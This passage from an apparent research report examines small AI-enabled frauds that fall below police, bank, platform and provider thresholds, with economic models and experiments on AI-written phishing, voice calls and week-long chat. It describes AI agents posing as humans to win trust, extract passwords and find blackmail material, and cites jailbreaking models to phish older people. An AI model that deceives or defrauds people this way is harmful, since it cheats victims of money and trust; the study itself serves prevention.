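# Governing small-scale AI misuse that falls below enforcement thresholds

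## What small-scale AI misuse is and who could act on it

Small-scale AI misuse is the use of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) for frauds, fakes and other deceptions that are individually too minor for an investigator to take up. Small frauds are much older than AI, but a chatbot can now hold conversations that once took up a swindler's whole afternoon, so a fraud that earns very little may now be worth attempting. Police forces, banks, online platforms and the companies that run AI models could all act against such misuse, and each has its own rules about which cases deserve attention.

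### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. An operator pays for access to a chatbot and connects it to thirty fake online shops and a few dozen dating profiles. The shops sell boots and garden furniture that do not exist. Through the dating profiles, the chatbot chats with people for a week or two and then asks for a train fare. Over six months it carries on 20,000 conversations, and 3,000 people send about £40 each, for a total of about £120,000.

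One of the 3,000 is a woman who ordered boots. She sees a single shop, where someone answered her questions about sizes politely and at once, and she may well conclude that it is badly run. If she does suspect fraud she may still keep quiet. Higson (2026), in *Fraud Investigation and Allocation Policy*, the rulebook of the Lancashire police in north-west England, gives several reasons why people who have lost money do not report it: the bank has already refunded them, they doubt that the police could do anything, or they do not know where to report. Nor does she have any way of telling that a chatbot wrote the replies. Her report, if she files one, will therefore not be an AI-related complaint, which is a fraud report in which the victim mentions AI. (Such a mention is no proof that the offender used AI, either.)

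Her bank sees a payment that she approved. This is authorised push payment fraud, in which the offender tricks the victim into sending the money. Since 7 October 2024 British banks have had to refund victims, with some exceptions, under the rules in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). There is no minimum claim, but a bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable, so a customer who loses £40 may get nothing back. The duty also excludes international payments, payments outside the two main British transfer systems, and civil disputes, in which a genuine supplier has failed to deliver. With only one complaint to go on, a bank clerk would find it hard to tell a fake boot shop from a genuine one that failed to deliver.

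The bank that holds the operator's account is better placed to link complaints. The victim's bank must notify it of a claim within two hours and can recover half of any refund from it, so it learns of victims who use many different banks. But it learns only of victims who claim, and a victim who expects nothing back has little reason to. The operator can also spread the money over several accounts.

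Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can tell the police through Report Fraud, a national service run by the City of London Police. Stop! Think Fraud's *What happens after you report fraud?* explains that the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau analyses the reports and passes lines of enquiry to local forces, which each decide whether to investigate. Sorting reports to decide which ones an officer will investigate is called triage. In the boot-shop case, the reports name different shops and different sweethearts, and each concerns about £40. To treat them as one case, the police need linkage, which means connecting separate reports or accounts to the same offender.

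The Police Foundation (2023), a British policing think tank, treated a fraud as serious if it involved losses of £100,000 or more, 50 or more known victims, or a high impact on the victim. Practitioners use similar criteria to pick priorities. The operator's 3,000 victims and £120,000 in losses meet the first two criteria, but only once someone has added up the reports, because no single report comes near either threshold.

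The platform that carries the dating profiles and the shops' advertisements sees accounts, messages and user complaints, but usually not the payment. A November 2025 Reuters article by Jeff Horwitz, now on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff used "organic" for scams that involve no paid advertising, including hoax dating profiles. The company classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem in 2022. Its staff estimated that in 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected nearly all valid user reports of fraudsters' messages. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the company fights scams aggressively.

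The remaining party that could act is the AI provider, the company that runs the AI model and sells or gives access to it. The provider can see every word the chatbot writes for the operator, in all 20,000 conversations, but almost nothing of what results from them. A polite answer about boot sizes is very ordinary chatbot output. Providers do carry out abuse monitoring, meaning automated and human checks for use that breaks their rules. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes the company's process. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context. If they find an offence that merits a ban, the company closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. The user can appeal.

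Reviewers who read the boot conversation alone would probably pass it. Aggregate detection, which means finding misuse from patterns across many accounts or conversations, could show them that the same customer's chatbot is playing the owner of thirty unrelated shops. Even if the provider notices and is sure, it will most likely just close the account. Most of OpenAI's enforcement stays between the company and the user, and the company notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A provider's decision to pass information about a user to the police or another authority is called a referral. OpenAI explains its test for referral in a document about violence, and the test hardly fits the loss of £40. If an operator downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, no provider monitors its use.

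A few other organizations can take limited action without knowing who the operator is. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examines websites that the public reports and works with hosting companies to remove the malicious ones, according to Stop! Think Fraud. A phone company can block the sender of a scam text. Either step removes only one shop or one number, which the operator can use the chatbot to replace the same day.

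### Diffuse misuse and four kinds of threshold

Diffuse misuse is misuse with many victims, each of whom loses little. "Misuse" here means using a system in a way that does not accord with its intended purpose. This is the broad sense used in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents whose terms follow the European Union's AI Act. It includes cases where someone turns a system to harm even though the system worked as designed. The boot shop's chatbot, for example, had no defect and served customers well.

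An enforcement threshold is the level of loss, harm or certainty below which an authority or company does not act on a case. It may be a written rule or an informal staff practice. The term covers at least four different things, and people who argue about "the threshold" for small cases often mean different ones.

One kind of threshold is a legal minimum, a sum below which the conduct is not the offence. A US federal statute on card and account fraud (text on govinfo) makes it a crime to use stolen card numbers and similar "access devices" to obtain $1,000 or more within a year. The US computer-fraud statute (also on govinfo) exempts fraud that obtains only computer use worth no more than $5,000 in a year. English law has no such minimum for ordinary fraud, so a lie that earns £40 can be fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, as Skidmore (2025) summarises it in *A 'victimless crime'?*, a person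 commits fraud by making a false representation, failing to disclose information or abusing a position of trust in order to gain an advantage or cause a loss.

Even the American minimums are less of an obstacle than they look, because the law often lets prosecutors add small sums together. At $40 a victim, 25 victims in a year make $1,000. *1013. Aggregation*, an archived page of US Department of Justice guidance for prosecutors, covers a separate $5,000 minimum for theft and allows the government to combine several thefts that belong to a single scheme. One federal appeals court also requires the thefts to fall within the same year. To use this, a prosecutor must know that the 25 payments went to one person, so the difficulty is again linking the cases, more than the statute.

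Police also triage conduct that is plainly criminal. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, assesses referrals on threat, harm, risk, viability and its own case acceptance criteria. New Zealand Police staff score volume-crime files on three factors and may close a file without further investigation if the total is too low. Skidmore criticizes British practice for sending fraud cases to forces according to how viable an investigation would be, with no common way of ranking them by harm to the victim. A short-staffed force can reasonably consider viability, but nearly every feature of the operator's business makes an investigation less viable, from the false names to the likelihood that the operator lives abroad.

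Companies mostly decide whether to ban a customer by how certain they are of wrongdoing, since a mistaken ban shuts out an honest customer. According to the Reuters article on the Pulitzer Prizes page, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95 per cent or more. Below that level, Meta charged suspected scammers higher rates to discourage them, so an advertiser it thought 80 per cent likely to be a fraudster could keep advertising by paying more.

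AI providers have published vaguer thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the grounds for a ban in *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. An older version, *Trust and Safety Warnings and Appeals*, linked warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account for customers who connect their own software to the model. The hypothetical operator would be such a customer, and counting across the account gives the company at least a chance of seeing the thirty shops together.

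A provider's threshold for referring an account to the police is higher than its threshold for banning it. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, but did not tell the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice president of the company, explained that staff had not found the credible and imminent planning that a referral then required. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which the company's system for catching returning offenders had missed. An operator of fake shops would also meet the threshold for a ban but not for a referral, and would fall much further short of the latter. Such an operator also has a stronger commercial reason to come back under another name.

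AI safety laws set much higher thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both laws mention "theft by false pretense" as conduct by a model that no human meaningfully supervises, but a fraud that took $40 from each victim would need more than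 25 million victims in a single incident to exceed $1 billion.

Legislators did not write these laws with boot shops in mind, and it would be unfair to call that a mistake. AI companies have set their own thresholds at a similar level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the limits that leading developers have proposed, defines misuse risk broadly enough to include any harm that a person causes with an AI system's help, but its two worked examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. As a result, the new systems for reporting AI incidents will produce almost no information about misuse spread across many small incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object to the phrase "a single incident" in California's law for this reason. They argue that the law has no provision for adding up incidents that each fall below the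 threshold, whereas the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already require firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause.

### Beyond fraud

Several kinds of diffuse misuse don't involve swindling a customer directly. A seller can have a chatbot write five hundred reviews of a kettle, and the shoppers who believe them and the seller's honest rivals lose money, though none of them could say how much. An employee can generate a restaurant receipt for an expenses claim, and a customer can request a refund by sending a retailer an AI-generated photograph of a cracked plate. In both cases the victim is a business that decides for itself whether checking is worth the trouble, and if it pays, the police never hear of it. Spam is the extreme case of diffuse harm, since each recipient loses only a few seconds.

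Sexual images made without the consent of the person shown also count as small-scale misuse, although they strain the definition. The victim may lose no money and still suffer badly. Authorities and companies handle these images as they handle the boot shop, treating each one as a single complaint with a low severity score. Gomez and colleagues point out that the severity scales regulators and researchers use for AI incidents have no good place for distress, emotional dependence or injury to a person's dignity, so these harms score in the middle range however deeply the victim feels them.

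The same caution applies to fraud. Skidmore stresses that its effects go well beyond the money. The man who sent £40 for a train fare had also spent two weeks believing that someone liked him. "Low-value" describes how an institution ranks a case, not how much it hurt the victim.

### Two questions for the evidence

The invented case shows only that harm could be shifting from a few large cases towards many small ones. A rise in reports of small frauds might come from AI, but it might also come from an easier reporting website or from older methods such as bulk text messages, so the evidence has to cover both the size of losses over time and AI's part in them. Thresholds make a shift harder to confirm, because cases that fall below them leave a thin record or none. A shortage of recorded small cases is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

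The other question is which actor can close the gap between the harm and the response. That actor would need to see the pattern, have the power to interrupt it, and have a reason to do so. In the boot-shop case, these are split among several actors. The provider has the conversations, the operator's bank has the money, and only the police can arrest anyone. Where an actor has no business reason to intervene, the law can supply one, as the British refund rules do for banks. Another route is means-and-instrumentalities liability in American consumer law, which makes a company answerable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. It could apply to the chatbot's seller even if nobody ever finds the operator.

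## Theory: why cheap generation favours many small harms

Criminologists were writing about crimes too small to investigate long before chatbots were available. In *Situating the Police in Cyberspace* (winter 2004/05), David Wall pointed out that stealing £1 million from a bank once took a team with a range of criminal skills, while networked computers could in principle let one person steal £1 from each of a million people. The thief gets the same sum either way, but police are far less likely to investigate the loss of £1 than a bank robbery.

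### Crimes too small to police

Wall, a British criminologist, named the difficulty of policing many small frauds after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Policing Cybercrimes* (Wall, 2007) explains that police decide what to investigate at a very local level and on a limited budget, and that an investigation has to be in the public interest. That is hard to show for any single small loss. The losses add up to a large sum, but the victims live in many jurisdictions, so no force considers the total when deciding whether to investigate.

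Wall also noticed that when one person with a computer can run an entire fraud, there are few accomplices who might talk to the police.

The early evidence came from Wall's research for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published in 2002. Wall examined the databases of one English or Welsh police force and found that the public reported only about 120 to 150 internet-related offences per million people in a year. Most were minor frauds, and the police took no further action on them. This supports the claim that police drop small cases, but it is weak evidence of how many small cases there were.

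The argument also does not explain why anyone would bother to steal £1 from each of a million people. Wall's example was spam, which costs almost nothing to send, but most people will not send £40 in response to a mass email. Whether small frauds are worth committing depends on what they cost the offender, and the useful literature on those costs is in economics.

### The offender's sums and society's

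Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The state can deter offences through the probability of conviction, p, and the size of the punishment, f. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the expected profit is the gain minus p × f.

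Harsher sentences do very little to deter a crime that the police almost never investigate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of conviction for any one £40 fraud is 1 in 10,000, and that the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing £10,000. The expected punishment is then £1. Doubling the sentence raises it to £2, which will not put off anyone who stands to gain £40. Raising the chance of conviction to 1 in 100 instead would bring the expected punishment to £100, which might deter them.

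The offender's time probably limited small frauds more than policing did. If a swindler could earn £10 an hour honestly and needs five hours of chat to get £40 from someone, the fraud loses money even with no police. A chatbot that does the talking for pennies removes that obstacle.

Becker also asked how many offenders society should leave unpunished, and the answer is not zero, because catching people costs money. In Becker's model society tries to minimise

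L = D + C + bpfO

where D is the net harm from offences, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and bpfO is the social cost of the punishments. O is the number of offences, and b is about zero for fines and more than one for prison, which costs the public money as well as hurting the prisoner. In 1965 American public spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. On figures like these, a police force that ignores a £40 fraud is making a defensible decision.

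Declining to investigate a £40 fraud stops being defensible if the same person committed 20,000 of them. Becker defined p as the share of offences that end in a conviction, and a single conviction can cover thousands of offences. An investigation that costs, say, £50,000 costs 1,250 times what one victim lost, but only a sixteenth of the £800,000 that all 20,000 victims lost. Linking the reports can therefore justify an investigation without giving small frauds any more weight. Becker noted that techniques such as fingerprinting make convictions cheaper, and good software for linking reports would have the same effect.

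### Mass fraud and tailored fraud

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to online crime in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). He argues that a fraud can last only if its average gain exceeds its average cost, with every failed attempt included. The cost covers finding people who will pay and turning what they give up into usable cash.

Herley sorted attacks by how their cost, C(N), grows with the number of people attacked, N. A mass email is "scalable" because reaching twice as many people costs barely more, so C(2N) is far smaller than 2 × C(N). An attack that takes effort for each target is non-scalable, and its cost rises in proportion to N. A fraudster could therefore send the same crude message to everybody or put more effort into a few people.

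Many frauds were only partly automated. Nigerian prince emails went out by the million, but a person had to deal with every reply. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, recall Herley's explanation that the emails were absurd because this put off everyone except the most gullible, which saved the fraudster from spending hours on people who would back out at the mention of money. Schneier and Raghavan predicted that language models would make this filter unnecessary, because a chatbot could talk to sceptics too without taking up the fraudster's time. They made this prediction within months of ChatGPT's release and offered no measurements.

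Herley's paper gives a way to work out the effect of cheaper conversation. Let d be the share of people from whom the fraudster could profit, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the fraud to break even. The fraudster then needs a visible sign, perhaps an occupation or a postcode, that is T/d times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be about 500 times as common. Such a sign would be hard to find. Even a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

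But T depends on the price of an attempt. Say that an attempt takes £2 worth of somebody's time and a success brings in £40, so that one in 20 must succeed, as in Herley's example. If a chatbot brings the cost down to 2p, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the sign need be only five times as common. At 0.4p the fraudster breaks even by talking to everyone and needs no sign at all. (These prices are invented too.)

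Most of the people a fraudster would newly find worth approaching are not rich. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), observes that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, since a few very rich people pull the average up. An attacker who puts effort into each target does best to concentrate on the wealthy few and ignore everyone else. Once each target takes almost no effort, the others become worth approaching too, and they have less to lose. The typical loss would then fall even if the rich lost as much as before.

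This is the best theoretical reason to expect more small harms, but it gives no reason to expect fewer large frauds.

### The model of Carlini and colleagues

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the economics into one line. They were writing about break-ins to computers, but the formula fits fraud as well:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack

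Profit per victim is what the attacker keeps from each victim after paying to turn access into money. The number of victims is everyone the attack affects. The cost of preparation is what the attacker spends before the first victim pays. For a break-in, this means finding a software weakness and working out how to use it, and for a fake shop it means the website, the photographs and the sales pitch.

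Preparation costs used to force attackers to work on a large scale. If a fraud costs £10,000 to set up and makes £40 a victim, the first 250 victims only cover the setup cost. If setup costs £400, the fraud makes a profit from the eleventh victim on. An operator could then run a fake shop for one town's football supporters, or in a language with few speakers, and close it after thirty sales. Such a shop would not meet the Police Foundation's criterion for a serious fraud, 50 known victims, even if all thirty customers reported it. Cheap preparation can therefore allow campaigns with few victims as well as small losses, which is a worse problem for the police than the one Wall described.

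Attackers who targeted many people also used to have to treat them all alike. Ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment, although many victims may have something else on the computer that they would pay more to protect. Finding it would have required someone to read the files. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, describes the same obstacle. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Language models can do the reading needed to find such details.

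Unreliable models are good enough for this work, as Carlini and colleagues point out. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model invents something, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. A real boot shop would be in trouble if its chatbot gave nonsense answers to one customer in ten, but a fake shop would be barely affected.

To test how well models can read, the researchers used a public collection of half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95 per cent of the items it flagged were correct. Scanning the whole collection cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. The researchers then gave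 another model each employee's mail and asked it to describe the employee's correspondents. With no further help, it identified that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Doing this for the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely at early 2025 prices, but expected prices to keep falling. One small model already beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. They warned against reading much into the exact counts, because people no longer email passwords as they did in 2002.

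The email test measured how well a model finds information that might be worth money. Nobody was blackmailed, so the profit term in the formula remains a guess. The test also gives some reason to expect larger losses per victim when reading emails is cheap, since a blackmailer who knows about the affair will ask for more than £40. The formula allows for both many small harms and better-aimed large ones, and cheaper models make both easier.

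### Twenty thousand victims, four hundred reports

Whichever approach offenders choose, the police will see the small harms least well. Suppose a larger version of the fake-shop business takes £40 from each of 20,000 victims, and 2 per cent of them report it. Real reporting rates come from surveys and vary with the size of the loss.

| What the police could be looking at | Victims | Losses |
|---|---|---|
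| The whole fraud | 20,000 | £800,000 |
| Every report, all linked | 400 | £16,000 |
| A quarter of the reports linked | 100 | £4,000 |
| Reports sorted by shop name, with 30 shops | about 13 per shop | about £530 per shop |

Linking all the reports perfectly would make the case four times larger, but its £16,000 would still be only a fiftieth of the money lost to the fraud. An officer who ranks cases by money would put it level with that of a single householder who lost £16,000 to a dishonest builder, even though the householder's one report covers the entire loss. The shops would reach the Police Foundation's £100,000 only if 2,500 victims, or one in eight, reported their losses.

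Ranking by the number of victims works much better. If all the reports are linked, 50 are enough to meet the Foundation's other criterion, and the police have 400. Even if they link only a quarter of those, they have 100. The case falls short again only if analysts sort the reports by shop name, which leaves about 13 victims per shop.

Ranking cases by number of victims would put a nuisance that cost 400 people £2 each above the case of a widow who lost her savings, so no sensible force would adopt it as its only rule. A force could still use the count to decide which files to look at twice. Analysts could also estimate the size of the whole fraud from the reports received. If they believe that 2 per cent of victims report, 400 reports imply 20,000 victims. The estimate can be useful even if it is inaccurate. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the same reports would imply 4,000 victims and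 losses of £160,000, which is still a serious fraud by the Foundation's measure.

### What an operator still has to pay for

All of this assumes that conversation was the expensive part of fraud. There is a respectable case that it wasn't.

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) examines thieves who steal bank passwords. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, and they can reverse a transfer when they discover it. The thief therefore needs a money mule, an often unwitting person who receives the stolen money and sends it on irreversibly. If the thief moves $100 from the victim to the mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad, the bank takes the $100 back from the mule when it discovers the theft. The victim loses nothing, the mule loses $90, and the thief gains $90. Few people will do this, and Herley estimated that a mule can be used only once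 or twice before transactions start to bounce.

As evidence that mules were scarce and passwords plentiful, Florêncio and Herley noted that stolen passwords sold for roughly 5 per cent of the money in the accounts. They also noted that Fidelity managed $1.3 trillion of its customers' money, while PayPal handled $12 billion of transactions in 2007. Yet 40 per cent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, and Fidelity and the three other largest American investment firms together drew less than 1 per cent of the attacks. Thieves went where it was easy to get money out. If that still holds, a chatbot that finds ten times as many victims is of little use to an operator who lacks the mules to move the money.

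The evidence is old and concerns stolen passwords. Someone who buys boots from a fake shop sends the money willingly and may never dispute the payment, so the operator has less need of a mule. But the operator still needs accounts to receive the money, and a shortage of accounts could favour larger frauds. If a bank closes an account after ten complaints, and 2 per cent of people who lose £40 complain, the account takes in about 500 payments, or £20,000, before it closes. If half the people who lose £2,000 complain, it takes in only 20 payments, but these come to £40,000, so an operator with few accounts would choose the larger fraud.

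Victims' attention is limited as well. Herley noted that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it attracts both defenders and rival criminals. Spam gives some idea of the result. Its text was practically free, yet the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Spam is an imperfect guide because it cannot answer a victim's questions, and Schneier and Raghavan argued that persuading victims had been the expensive part of a scam, rather than sending the opening message.

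The most direct evidence on how much labour persuasion takes comes from scam workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run romance scams. The scams steer victims into fake cryptocurrency investments after weeks of friendly messages. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent did the scripted work of finding victims and winning their trust. They asked early about jobs, family and investments, and dropped people who had little money or replied too rarely. They were solving Herley's selection problem by hand, which suggests that labour did limit the number of victims.

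If chat became free, the syndicates would have less reason to drop poorer prospects, but the interviews give reason to doubt that they would turn to small frauds. Senior specialists take over when it is time to extract the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect that to continue. The specialists' time would remain scarce, so a syndicate would be unlikely to use it on a £40 fraud and would instead have the chatbots look for more people with savings. Cheap chat therefore favours small frauds mainly where software can handle every step through to payment, as it can in a fake shop.

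The other reason is cost. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned ChatGPT, which staff used to translate, polish and draft messages, but they also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. A person working alone has no such workers, and so gains far more from a chatbot than these syndicates do. Any growth in small frauds may therefore come largely from newcomers.

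### Data that could settle it

Comparing two kinds of small fraud could help separate the rival explanations. If the need for conversation limited small frauds, those that require a lot of it, such as dating profiles that lead to a request for a train fare, should have multiplied since about 2023, while those that require none, such as texts about a fake parcel fee, should have grown much less. An easier reporting website would probably raise the figures for both, so it would not distort the comparison.

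If the supply of bank accounts limits fraud, the number of frauds should follow the number of accounts criminals can get, and better chatbots should raise the price of accounts and the commissions paid to money mules. Banks know how many payments an account received before they closed it and how large those payments were. Prices on criminal markets are harder to find, but Florêncio and Herley based an argument on the price of stolen passwords, and current price series for both passwords and accounts would show which is scarce now.

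If offenders are using cheaper labour to commit larger frauds, the largest losses should grow while the number of small ones stays roughly level. To test this, researchers need the whole distribution of losses in each year, because the average can change with either the size of large losses or the number of small ones. They need both totals and shares. If small frauds doubled while large ones tripled, harm would not have moved from large crimes to small ones. Surveys that ask a random sample of people what they lost, and how, would show the distribution better than police records do.

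Transcripts of the conversations would help too, but *Victim as a Service* (2025) explains that few complete ones exist for long scams, and that investigators who pose as victims have to write the messages themselves for weeks. The paper instead has a language model play the victim. Such decoys could test the labour theory quite directly. Researchers could give some decoys good jobs and savings and others almost nothing, then record how long scammers persist with each. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues described, workers soon dropped people with little money. If scammers now spend weeks on a decoy with almost no money, conversation has become cheap enough to make poor people worth defrauding.

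## Experiments: how well AI carries out small deceptions

Whether a £40 fraud is worth attempting depends on what an attempt costs and how often it succeeds, and since 2023 researchers have tried to measure both. For ethical reasons, none of the experiments below took money from a member of the public. They measured earlier steps, such as whether people clicked a link or gave a password over the phone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked volunteers how suspicious its personalised fraudulent emails looked, because sending them to their intended targets raised serious ethical concerns.

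### Emails

Most of the work concerns phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to make someone click a link or give up private details. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, with a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then split them at random into four groups. Of the people who received an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent both for an email by human experts and for emails that AI (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote after looking each person up online. It was 56 per cent when a person checked the AI's work. Each AI email cost about four cents. The researchers also did the same job by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes a person.

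The percentages work out to 14 clicks among 26 people for the AI and 13 among 24 for the experts. With groups this small, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The tasks also differed, since the AI tailored each email to one person, while the experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group and did just as well.

AI seems to have improved quickly. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30 to 44 per cent clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people had designed using a set of expert rules.

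However, people who have signed up for a study and expect its emails are easy to fool. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long experiment inside a company before generative AI was in common use, employees clicked on 5.67 per cent of 117,864 simulated phishing emails. The 54 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a real campaign would achieve, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a paper on modelling the risk of AI-assisted attacks, still cites it.

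Older people clicked much less often. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists and sent 268 chatbot-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked. Most received more than one email, so the rate per email was about 4.5 per cent, close to that of the company's employees. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. It also can't rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta's model drew 8 clicks out of 91 and those from OpenAI's drew none out of 33, but a few clicks either way would change the order.

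One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers they had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. A click does not always lead to a loss, and research on phishing emails provides little evidence of how often it does.

The largest comparison tested employees who had not volunteered. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the security staff of a large public university sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees as part of their usual training. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote the emails from the same instructions. GPT-4's emails did about as well as the professional's overall, and significantly better when the subject was a coming solar eclipse. The emails bypassed the university's filters and appeared to come from inside it, so the click rates would not carry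 over to emails from strangers. The researchers also edited the professional's drafts to bring them closer to the AI's in subject and urgency, which may have narrowed the gap between them.

This is good evidence about persuasion but weak evidence about many small frauds, since mass emails were already cheap. AI saves money where each target needs a different message or a reply.

### Phone calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested phishing by voice, or "vishing", in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from GPT-4 Turbo speaking through a synthetic voice, and in one of them the caller tried to get a secret, such as a password. In total, 124 participants (52 per cent) gave it away. The share was 77 per cent among those who had received no warning and a third among those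 who had received the strongest warnings.

These calls cost an average of $0.39 each, nearly three quarters of it for the synthetic voice. Given the success rates, each success cost about $0.50 among unwarned people and $1.16 among the most heavily warned, more than twice as much. Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that the calls would be profitable even in the most heavily warned group if the secret was worth more than $1.16.

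Those costs are among the better evidence for the theory that small frauds have become worth attempting, since no human caller has to stay on the line. The success rates deserve less trust. Participants were guarding an invented password for an invented employer, and they were being paid to deal with callers. The researchers also excluded 20 people whose answering machines took the call, though a real fraudster would reach answering machines too. There were no human callers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 52 per cent was due to AI. After learning that the caller was an AI, 82 per cent of participants reported that they had suspected a machine at once or after a few exchanges. If that is right, many people gave secrets to a caller they suspected was a machine.

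A phone scammer has to persuade the victim and also use what the victim gives away. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested only the second task in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*. A voice agent built on GPT-4o attempted five kinds of scam five times each, while a researcher played a victim who believed everything. The agent completed 36 per cent of the attempts, and the successful ones cost between $0.12 and $2.51. The most expensive was a bank transfer, which took 26 actions on a real bank's website and worked once in five tries. Many of the failures in other scams came from mishearing a username or password, which better speech recognition would largely fix.

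The published costs leave out failed calls. If a failed call costs as much as a successful one, each successful bank transfer costs about $12.50. That is far too much for a fraud that takes £5 from each victim, but cheap for one that empties an account. On these figures, scams that require the most work on the victim's accounts make more financial sense when they take a large sum from each victim, as the last section suggested for the later stages of romance scams.

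### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews with scam workers appeared in the last section, also ran an experiment on trust. Twenty-two people chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent of participants complied with the AI's request and 18 per cent with the human's, or roughly ten people against four. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages.

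The experiment lasted a week, about as long as the dating profiles in the invented boot-shop case chat before asking for a train fare, so it is closer to small fraud than its subject suggests. It also tested whether a machine can keep up a friendship without being recognized as a machine, which the email studies could not test. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all ended up believing they were talking to a person.

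Several things weaken the comparison with human partners. The employees fitted the chats into their ordinary jobs and were neither experienced fraudsters nor people working under threat. They recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. Participants also had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas real targets can stop replying after the first message, and most presumably do.

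Most importantly, someone who installs a free app to please a friend may refuse to send that friend £40, and may be even less willing to send £4,000. Gressel and colleagues do not claim that their rates predict financial losses.

### A seventy-dollar delivery fee

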